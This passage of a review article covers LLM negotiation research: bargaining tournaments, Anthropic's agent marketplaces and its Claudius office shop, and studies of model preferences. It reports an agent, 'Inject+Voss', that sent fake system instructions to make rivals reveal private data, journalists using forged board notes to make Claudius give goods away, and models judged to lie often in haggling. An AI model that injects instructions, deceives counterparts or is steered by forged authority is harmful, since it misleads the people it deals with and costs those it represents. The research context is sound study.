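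Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share. It also closed the fewest deals, so conceding didn't help it reach agreement. But as a seller it did as well as GPT-4.1. This difference between roles makes concern for the other side a less plausible explanation for its concessions. Qwen3-Max's behavior also depended on its role in the supply-contract experiment, where it was a tough buyer and a soft seller.

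The share of the surplus that o3 left to its opponent also depended heavily on who the opponent was. As a seller, o3 left 12 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent to a copy of itself. As a buyer, it left 38 percent to DeepSeek-V3 and 68 percent to a copy of itself. It had the same instructions to maximize its own gain throughout, so none of these figures alone measures how generous o3 is.

When no deal could benefit both sides, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash to do so in 9.5 percent. It never got a copy of itself to sell at a loss. The sellers' prompts forbade such sales, so they were mistakes rather than generosity.

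Five models are too few to show that a high opening price causes good results. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so o3 may simply have been the best at following that advice.

### Training a model to hold out, then to settle

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earn a high reward. The reward was

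reward = 0.5 × (readable messages) + 0.5 × (working commands) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + surplus share

Each term ran from 0 to 1, and the surplus share counted as 0 when there was no deal.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' shares, and reinforcement learning mostly reversed the gain. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's share rose from 22 to 41 percent and then fell to 20 percent. After imitation, the 14B seller demanded so much that it closed only 49 percent of possible deals, down from 97 percent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99 percent.

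For the 14B seller, settling more readily was an improvement. Before training, it reached a deal in 97 percent of negotiations and got 39 percent of the surplus in those deals, for an average of 38 percent if failed negotiations count as zero. After imitation, it reached a deal in 49 percent of negotiations and got at most 68 percent of the surplus in those deals, so its average was at most 34 percent. After reinforcement learning, its average was about 40 percent.

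However, the reward counted an agent's surplus share as zero both when it walked away from a bad deal and when it accepted a loss, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away. When no good deal existed, the 8B seller sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4 percent of cases before training, 0.5 percent after imitation and 4 percent again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the figure after reinforcement learning was 6.5 percent. A model trained this way can seem accommodating even though its reward does not depend on how well the other side does.

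### Agents that overspend

Some agents give money away because they fail to follow simple limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models negotiate over real cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20 percent below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price.

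Qwen2.5 7B went over its budget about 12 percent of the time as a buyer and sold below cost about 8 percent of the time as a seller. GPT-4.1's rates were about 2 and 1 percent. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article on the study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes an agent that agreed to pay 900 dollars for an iPhone when its budget was 500. This agent would look extremely generous if judged only by how much money it left the seller.

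Larger budgets led buyers to bargain less hard. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer with little money can stay within budget only at a low price. But buyers with plenty of money also tended to accept the first price they could afford, although their prompt told them to get the lowest price possible. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

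Stronger models took advantage of weaker ones. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5, it paid 14 percent less on average than when it bought from a copy of itself. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid only 1 to 2 percent extra. The 14 percent is a fall in price, although both the study and Stanford HAI describe it as lost profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so its profit would fall by more than 14 percent.

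Larger Qwen2.5 models got better terms as both buyers and sellers, which skill explains more easily than kindness does. Liang and Xu similarly conclude from their supply-contract experiment that capability determines how much of the available surplus agents realize.

### When both sides know the exact values

Negotiating well depends partly on guessing the other side's reservation price. In some of the experiments in *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told both agents the exact values, so neither had to guess. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly against copies of themselves, and told every agent to maximize its own gain.

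Revealing exact values is a way to test fairness. A player who learns them should move towards an even split if it is fair-minded and away from one if it is selfish, as with the two imaginary buyers who learned the seller's true cost.

In one set of experiments, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item and could exchange two, four or six messages. The last message could only be an acceptance or a refusal. With two messages and known values, this is an ultimatum game over the surplus, and GPT-5.1 played it almost exactly as a selfish player would. When the seller made the offer and the buyer accepted, the seller kept 97 percent of the surplus on average, compared with 69 percent when the agents knew only that some profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the seller got 0.4 percent, compared with 27 percent when the values were unknown.

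Yet GPT-5.1 (or GPT-5, since the label is doubtful) offered 45 percent in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game. The payoffs have the same structure in both experiments. The most likely explanation for the difference is framing, since the model had to divide a sum in one experiment, while in the other it played a role in a sale with instructions to maximize its gain. A model's ultimatum offer may therefore not predict its behavior even in another ultimatum game, if that game is presented as a sale.

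Longer conversations led most models to more even deals. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal as

score = 4 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one side takes everything. With exact values, Claude Opus 5.5's average score for completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. If all its deals were alike, that would be a change from a 94–6 split to a 64–36 split. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.06 to 0.83.

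Neither fairness nor perfect selfish reasoning explains this well. A fair-minded player would also have offered an even split when the limit was two messages. With a limit of six, a perfectly selfish player who opens would still take nearly everything, because it also makes the last possible offer, in the fifth message, and can refuse every offer before that. GPT-5.1 often did wait for the last offer. When the agents knew the exact values, 57 percent of its negotiations got that far, compared with 17 percent when they knew less, and it usually demanded more in the last offer than in its previous one. Sellers using Grok 4.7 still kept 99 percent when they opened.

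Knowing each other's exact values could also reduce the agents' total gain. In another set of experiments, two agents swapped resources that they valued differently. GPT-6 Sol reached 98 percent of the maximum total gain when each agent knew only how the other ranked the resources, but 91 percent when each knew the other's exact values. With exact values, its agents made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72 to 86 percent because the extra information helped it find better trades. GPT-6 Sol had already found nearly all of these trades from the rankings alone, so it mostly used the exact values to demand more.

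The losses were larger in an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price without talking. Suppose everyone knows that an item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the seller asks for 95 and the buyer bids 65, there is no sale. When Claude Opus 5.5's agents knew the exact values, they realized 64 percent of the possible gains, down from 95 percent. Nobody received the lost gains, so the tougher demands hurt both sides.

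### Offers that ask for agreement

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and specialized programs play the same trading game. Players could not send messages, so the game wasn't free-form negotiation, but the study shows what kinds of offers people and models make over several turns.

Three players each started with ten chips of every color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other color. Players took turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse. The 216 human participants earned real money from their gains. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents are programs that infer other players' values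 from their decisions and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Each game had only one type of player.

With three colors of chips, people achieved 59 percent of the maximum total gain, GPT-4o achieved 62 percent, and Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent, depending on the version of the game. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have left them with a loss. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

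Swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't necessarily split the gain evenly. A player who values red chips at 20 cents and blue chips at 90 gains 70 cents by trading a red chip for a blue one, whatever the other player gains. People seem to have used equal numbers as a simple rule for fairness when they couldn't see each other's values, and they could still profit while following it.

The models' seemingly more generous offers may have been attempts to reach agreement. Other models accepted most of these offers, and by trading early, models often used up chips they needed for better trades later. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogues may have taught models to avoid refusals, though they say the cause is unclear.

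Like ultimatum offers, the trading game alone can't show whether a model is generous or only trying to avoid refusal. The difference would matter in a negotiation, because a model that is only trying to avoid refusal should offer less once it knows that the other side will accept anyway.

### Warm words and hard bargaining

A negotiator can also be friendly without giving anything up. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. All the agents ran on the same model, so any consistent differences between them must come from their prompts. The organizers had a language model score each prompt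 from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning).

Warm agents were more likely to reach deals. Aggressive agents sometimes got better terms when they reached one, but they were more likely to end up with nothing. Suppose an aggressive agent gets 70 percent of the surplus when it makes a deal, but reaches a deal in only half its negotiations. It averages 35 percent, which is less than the 45 percent averaged by an agent that gets 50 percent and reaches a deal nine times out of ten.

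MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the prompts. "The Art of the Deal" instructed its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away, so this agent struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" instructed its agent to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned "to get every drop of value". This agent did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. Because it was warm in pursuit of a selfish goal, warmth in this competition is not a measure of fairness.

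This is compatible with the success of o3, which made the most aggressive opening offers and still closed nearly all its deals. The model was aggressive about price, whereas the competition scored the attitude that a prompt asked for, and an agent can ask for three times its cost in a friendly way.

The competitors wrote their own prompts, so those who made them warm may also have given better advice in other respects. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

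The agent "Inject+Voss" was among the best at claiming value because it tricked its counterparts. It sent them a message disguised as a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to last, and many revealed their private information. The resulting splits reflect the counterparts' tendency to follow such instructions more than how either side values fairness, and no dictator or ultimatum game would have revealed that weakness.

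### Models against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted exercises from MBA negotiation courses at an American business school. They compared 13 models and also had students negotiate with one another and with GPT-5. Each conversation lasted up to six rounds.

When GPT-5 haggled with students over the price of a property, it got 60 percent of the surplus on average. GPT-5 was always the buyer and the student always the seller, so the roles may have contributed to its larger share. In a job negotiation over several issues, with randomly assigned roles, GPT-5 got 46 percent and the students 54 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in 40 sessions. The students had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation.

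In another job negotiation, researchers measured the two sides' combined gains. Pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the maximum, pairs of GPT-5 agents 96 percent and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's result rose to 90 percent when the researchers added steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round. These steps didn't change the agent's assigned goals, so its lower result without them was probably due more to poor planning than to indifference to its counterpart.

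Zhu and colleagues also had language models judge how often each negotiator lied and what reputation it would earn. They hid the negotiators' identities from these judges and checked the judgments against human ones. The judged lie rates were 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 percent for Grok 4. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputation scores despite its high lie rate.

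Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to do slightly better. Each standard deviation increase in this difference was associated with getting about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, while each standard deviation increase in reputation advantage was associated with getting 1.8 points less. These correlations don't establish cause. For example, judges may give a negotiator a worse reputation because it drove a hard bargain.

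Many models also lied more when only the price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23 percent when negotiating several issues and 50 percent when haggling over price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling relies more on claims that nobody can check, such as costs and outside offers. The usual trust game wouldn't reveal this difference, because the trustee doesn't need to say anything.

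### Models tested in both kinds of task

The table compares the results of several models that appear in both the earlier game studies and these negotiation and trading experiments. The splits come from Polachek and colleagues, and the cooperation rates from Affonso's repeated dilemmas.

| Model | In the games | When negotiating or trading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Gives 0%, offers 4% | Among the strongest of nine models |
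| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gives 41%, offers 37% | Lags behind most models in haggling over price |
| GPT-4o | Gives 46%, offers 35% | Often offers more chips than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gives 7%, offers 1.5% | Often offers more chips than it asks for |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cooperates about 70% of the time | Gains less jointly than pairs of students |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperates about 28% of the time | Softest buyer of five models |

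Choices in the games would have correctly predicted how the first three models negotiate, but not how Gemini 1.5 Pro does. It is one of the stingiest models in the games but makes the same kind of concessions as GPT-4o when trading. Gemini 2.5 Flash also looks uncooperative in the dilemmas, yet it is easy to bargain down. The researchers used different prompts and opponents, so we can't tell from these six cases how often the games predict negotiation correctly.

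Claude Opus 4.5's seemingly contradictory results partly reflect a difference between the two tasks. A model can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by picking one of two given options, but in a job negotiation, two agents have to work out which terms would benefit them both, and an agent that tries to cooperate may not find them.

An even split in a game is also a poor predictor of where a negotiation will end. Shah and colleagues conclude that models tend to anchor near one end of the range in which a deal is possible, whatever their bargaining power, while people adapt to the situation. Where a model ends up in that range may depend more on its role and target price than on any idea of a fair split.

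Small models overpaid in negotiations, as results from the games suggested they would. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offered well over half in the ultimatum game, and Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget more often than any other model in the consumer study. The games can predict negotiation without measuring fairness if the smallest models give too much in both tasks because they misjudge what the other side will accept or lose track of the numbers.

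## Agents trading real goods for people

In most tournaments, the experimenters decided what each item was worth and told the agents. An agent that trades someone's belongings has to find out from the owner what the items are worth, and a bad deal costs the owner real money. Anthropic has run three experiments of this kind, mostly with its own staff. In two of them, both marketplaces, the choice of model affected the results more clearly than the negotiating style people asked for. In the third, an office shop, customers talked the agent into selling at a loss.

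### One market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. People later received the budget as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

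The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the people they represented. Anthropic ran four markets in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

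People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had filled in a survey about all four.

### What a stronger model was worth

People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, so comparing their results gives good evidence of the model's effect. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, which is a large difference because the average person took part in fewer than six deals per market.

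Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. These two effects nearly cancel, so prices should be about the same whether everyone has Opus or everyone has Haiku. The stronger model mainly helps its user at the expense of someone with a weaker one.

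The price difference was sometimes much larger for individual items. An Opus agent asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, probably in part because the two groups didn't buy the same things. The estimates for identical items are more reliable, but they could still be too high. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals as well as at haggling over them.

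### Deals that seemed fair to both groups

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse prices. The survey asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

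An average near 4 could mean that people thought the deals were fair, or that unfair deals favoring opposite sides averaged out. The rankings are easier to interpret. Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each of four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

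People might not notice a difference of two or three dollars because it is small, and someone who wanted a particular snowboard may care more about getting it than about the price. Unlike responders in the ultimatum game, buyers also saw only the price and not how it divided the surplus, so their satisfaction with a deal is weak evidence that they would knowingly accept an unequal split.

### Asking for a tough negotiator

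Participants asked for very different negotiating styles. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to help other people explore hobbies, and wanted his colleagues to see him as nice and "not a haggler". If his agent sold something at a low price, it may have been following his instructions.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had sold their items for about $6 more, but their asking prices also started about $26 higher. When Anthropic looked at how far each sale price rose above the seller's minimum towards the asking price, the effect of aggressive instructions shrank to about a dollar.

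The table compares the effect of the stronger model with that of aggressive instructions.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (not significant) | +5.2 points (not significant) |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | About +$1 (not significant) |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

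Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions might have saved buyers as much as Opus did, or cost them several dollars. People also chose their own instructions but were randomly assigned models, so those who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways, such as owning more valuable things. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

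The agents responded to instructions about style. A participant called Rowan asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout. It also said in its request for a bicycle that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. That price is halfway between the two offers, but it doesn't necessarily split the surplus evenly.

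### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent understood the person it represented. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agent could still easily trade away the wrong book.

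Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The San Francisco market had a similar problem when one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

In the haggling example, a fair-minded buyer overpaid because it was wrong about the seller's cost. An agent trading goods can also be wrong about what its own side wants. If it swaps a history book for a thriller, not knowing that the person it represents prefers history, that person loses and the other side may gain, just as if the agent had been generous. This mistake can't happen in dictator and ultimatum games, because the players are dividing money, and more money is always better for the person who gets it.

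Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the San Francisco market gives, because the researchers deliberately varied the instructions instead of relying on what people asked for, though the result may not hold for other instructions.

### A shopkeeper that gave in

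In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, using a small fridge with a self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Customers tried to get the better of the agent, whereas colleagues trading books have little reason to cheat one another.

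Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and that it let many people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

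Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. That may explain the discounts, but it doesn't explain how Claudius responded to a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. Selling the drinks would have pleased the customer and made a large profit, so neither kindness nor self-interest accounts for that answer.

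Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had better tools for researching prices and tracking customers. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, but how much each change contributed is unknown because the models, tools and instructions all changed in the same phase, and staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

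A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. After it started, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which gave up the whole price rather than part of it. The chief executive told Claudius to keep a margin of at least 50 percent, yet approved its requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

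Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once by using forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. Claudius approved a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

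The forged notes worked by misleading Claudius about what its employer wanted. If the board really had suspended the chief executive, Claudius might have been right to follow the board's decision. The money lost that way measures how easily people could fool Claudius, not how much it would give away if it understood the situation.

### Why a number can matter more than a tone

Negotiating styles had a weak effect in Anthropic's markets, whereas changing which side was impatient in Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment shifted the buyer's share of the surplus by 31 percentage points. Both the styles and the patience levels were set by text in a prompt, but patience was part of an agent's objective, because each round of delay multiplied the agent's profit by its patience number.

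An agent that expects a profit of $100 in the next round should refuse a profit below $90 now if its patience is 0.9, but accept anything above $40 if its patience is 0.4. Instructing the agent to sound tough doesn't change either threshold. The instruction can help only if it changes the agent's offers or how the other side reacts to them.

A minimum price has a similar effect. If a seller will take $20 and a buyer will pay $30, the agents can settle anywhere in between, whatever their tone. Raising the minimum to $28 rules out most of those prices. The aggressive sellers in San Francisco fit this pattern, since their higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of the extra money they received. This isn't proof, because they may simply have had better things to sell.

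The agent also has to act on the number. The shop's chief executive stated a minimum margin but kept approving exceptions to it. By contrast, having to look up costs before quoting a price made Claudius's prices more realistic.

Other differences between the settings would also make instructions look weaker in Anthropic's markets. Liang and Xu compared extreme values of patience in negotiations where neither side could go elsewhere. An agent in San Francisco that met an aggressive seller could look for another item, and the person it represented would later have to face that seller in the office. Style did matter in MIT's negotiation contest, where competitors wrote whole strategies into their prompts and warm agents closed more deals.

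### What the games would have predicted

Anthropic didn't test these agents in economic games, but Affonso tested both models from the San Francisco market in repeated dilemmas. Opus 4.5 cooperated about 70 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 40 percent. In the market, Opus sold for more and paid less than Haiku, the opposite of what we would expect if more cooperative models were softer bargainers.

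Haiku left more money to the other side whether it was buying or selling. This could reflect generosity or lack of skill, but lack of skill is more likely because Haiku cooperated less in the dilemmas. With only two models, though, a game with no predictive value would get their order wrong half the time by chance. Both models also come from one company, so these markets can't show whether agents from different developers bargain differently.

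The San Francisco market would have suited a test of whether games predict the effects of instructions, because its 69 agents had 69 different prompts and, in the all-Opus markets, ran on the same model. Anthropic could have given each agent a dictator game under its own prompt and compared the amount it gave with the prices it later agreed to. With 69 agents, a correlation of about 0.24 would have been statistically significant, although the small sums and the different belongings would have added a lot of noise.

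## What these results can show about a model's values

Saying that a model values fairness goes further than reporting that it offered half, because it proposes a reason for the offer and implies predictions about situations that nobody has tested. A useful definition is that a model values fairness if it tends to knowingly give something up for a more even outcome, in more than one kind of situation. This definition covers only behavior and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

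### From an offer to a value

Suppose a model offers 5 of 10 dollars in an ultimatum game. The conclusion that it values fairness depends on at least five further claims, each of which could be false for a different reason.

| Claim | What could make it false | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model understood what its offer would lead to | Planning errors | Ask what each player gets under each possible offer |
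| It would also give half to someone who couldn't refuse | Beliefs about the other side | Repeat the split as a dictator game |
| It would offer half if the prompt gave it no goal | Instructions | Remove the goal, or reverse it |
| It was responding to the payoffs in front of it | A learned textbook answer | Use payoffs that don't appear in the literature |
| It would favor even splits in other positions | The assigned role | Make it a buyer, a seller or someone's agent |

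Qwen3-8B accepted offers that were worth less than refusing, so we can't infer its preferences from what it accepted. Claude Opus 4.1 gave away almost nothing once recipients couldn't refuse, and Llama 3.3 70B was far less generous with a user's 10 dollars than with its own.

Small doubts about each of the five claims add up. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

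An even offer is stronger evidence that a model values fairness if models that don't value fairness rarely make one. Suppose that in the ultimatum game, fair models offer half 95 percent of the time and other models do so 60 percent of the time, because they expect low offers to fail or have learned that half is the usual answer. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be either kind should, after one even offer, raise the chance that it is fair from 50 to 61 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). If fair models also give half 95 percent of the time in a dictator game, but other models do so only 20 percent of the time, one even offer there would raise the chance from 50 to 83 percent.

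Running the ultimatum prompt another hundred times would add little evidence about the model's values. A model that offers half because it expects low offers to fail will probably offer half every time.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model that consistently ranks one outcome above another may still do nothing extra to bring about the outcome it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

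The researchers first had each model choose many times between two outcomes of the same kind, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another. From these choices they calculated a score for every outcome. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the model was to choose the outcome with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers had held back from the calculation, so by this standard the models had coherent preferences.

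The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task under two versions of the prompt. In one, the sponsor promised to fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

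The preferred outcomes didn't work as incentives. The judges favored the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges favored the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
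| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeal to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could recognize better work and the models could produce it. The margin of error for preferred outcomes extends to 53.6 percent, so their average effect is unlikely to be larger than about an eighth of the appeal's effect.

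Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several simpler explanations. Larger gaps between the two outcomes didn't increase the effect, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models did no better work when told it could save 1,000 people than when they were in a competition with no stated outcome.

The result for harmful outcomes complicates this, because models still did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed refusals. The outcome of their work could therefore affect its quality. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a specific learned response that the general ranking of outcomes doesn't capture.

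The experiment is about effort, whereas a dictator game only requires a choice, since a dictator that prefers an even split just has to name one. Negotiating involves both, because accepting an offer is a choice but finding a trade that helps both sides takes effort. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt that a model that prefers fairness would search hard for a good joint deal than that it would accept one. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues with a similar pattern, in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

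Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way aren't "desires" that motivate behavior the way similar preferences might in animals. That is a reasonable reading of their four writing tasks, but they didn't test the most advanced models, and they note that goal-directed behavior could appear in other settings.

### How the answer format changes the result

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. Games are supposed to measure revealed preferences. For language models the distinction is less clear, since both a reported preference and a choice in a hypothetical game are text written in response to a prompt.

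Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two kinds in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each model. The stated ranking came from asking which of two values mattered more in general. The revealed ranking came from the model's choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which values conflicted. (These dilemmas were also hypothetical, so "revealed" here means only that the model chose an action.)

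The match between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed:

- When models had to pick one option in both tasks, the correlation varied widely from model to model. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2.
- When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the general comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose for many of them. For Llama 3.1 405B it reached about 0.7.
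- When models could answer "equal" or "depends" in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The improvement makes sense if some forced answers are nearly random. If a model has no clear preference between privacy and creativity, a forced answer still counts towards its ranking, while "depends" removes that comparison and leaves those where its preference is clearer. In the general comparisons, models gave one of the two neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, so forced choices had often recorded a preference where the model had no clear one.

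The drop in the third condition is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers when they calculated the rankings, and some models gave almost only neutral answers. A ranking built from the few remaining choices would be unstable even if the model had consistent values.

A standard dictator game forces the model to name a split, so it can't answer that the split depends on whose money it is. If the model would otherwise give that answer, its split partly reflects assumptions about details the prompt left out. Researchers could let models decline to name a split, then check whether the splits they still give predict negotiation better than forced splits do. The negotiation should keep its forced choices, since a buyer eventually has to accept an offer or walk away.

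*Mind the Gap* also casts some doubt on whether instructions carry over from one setting to another. The researchers put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further from it. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of prompt improved agreement by about 23 percent for a set of three values but only about 4 percent for a set of six. The personas that worked well for Abels and colleagues mostly had one dominant priority, so an agent with a long list of priorities may be much less predictable.

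### Models that do the task they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten developers. Each model had to choose one task from each pair and then start doing it, so its choices had consequences.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

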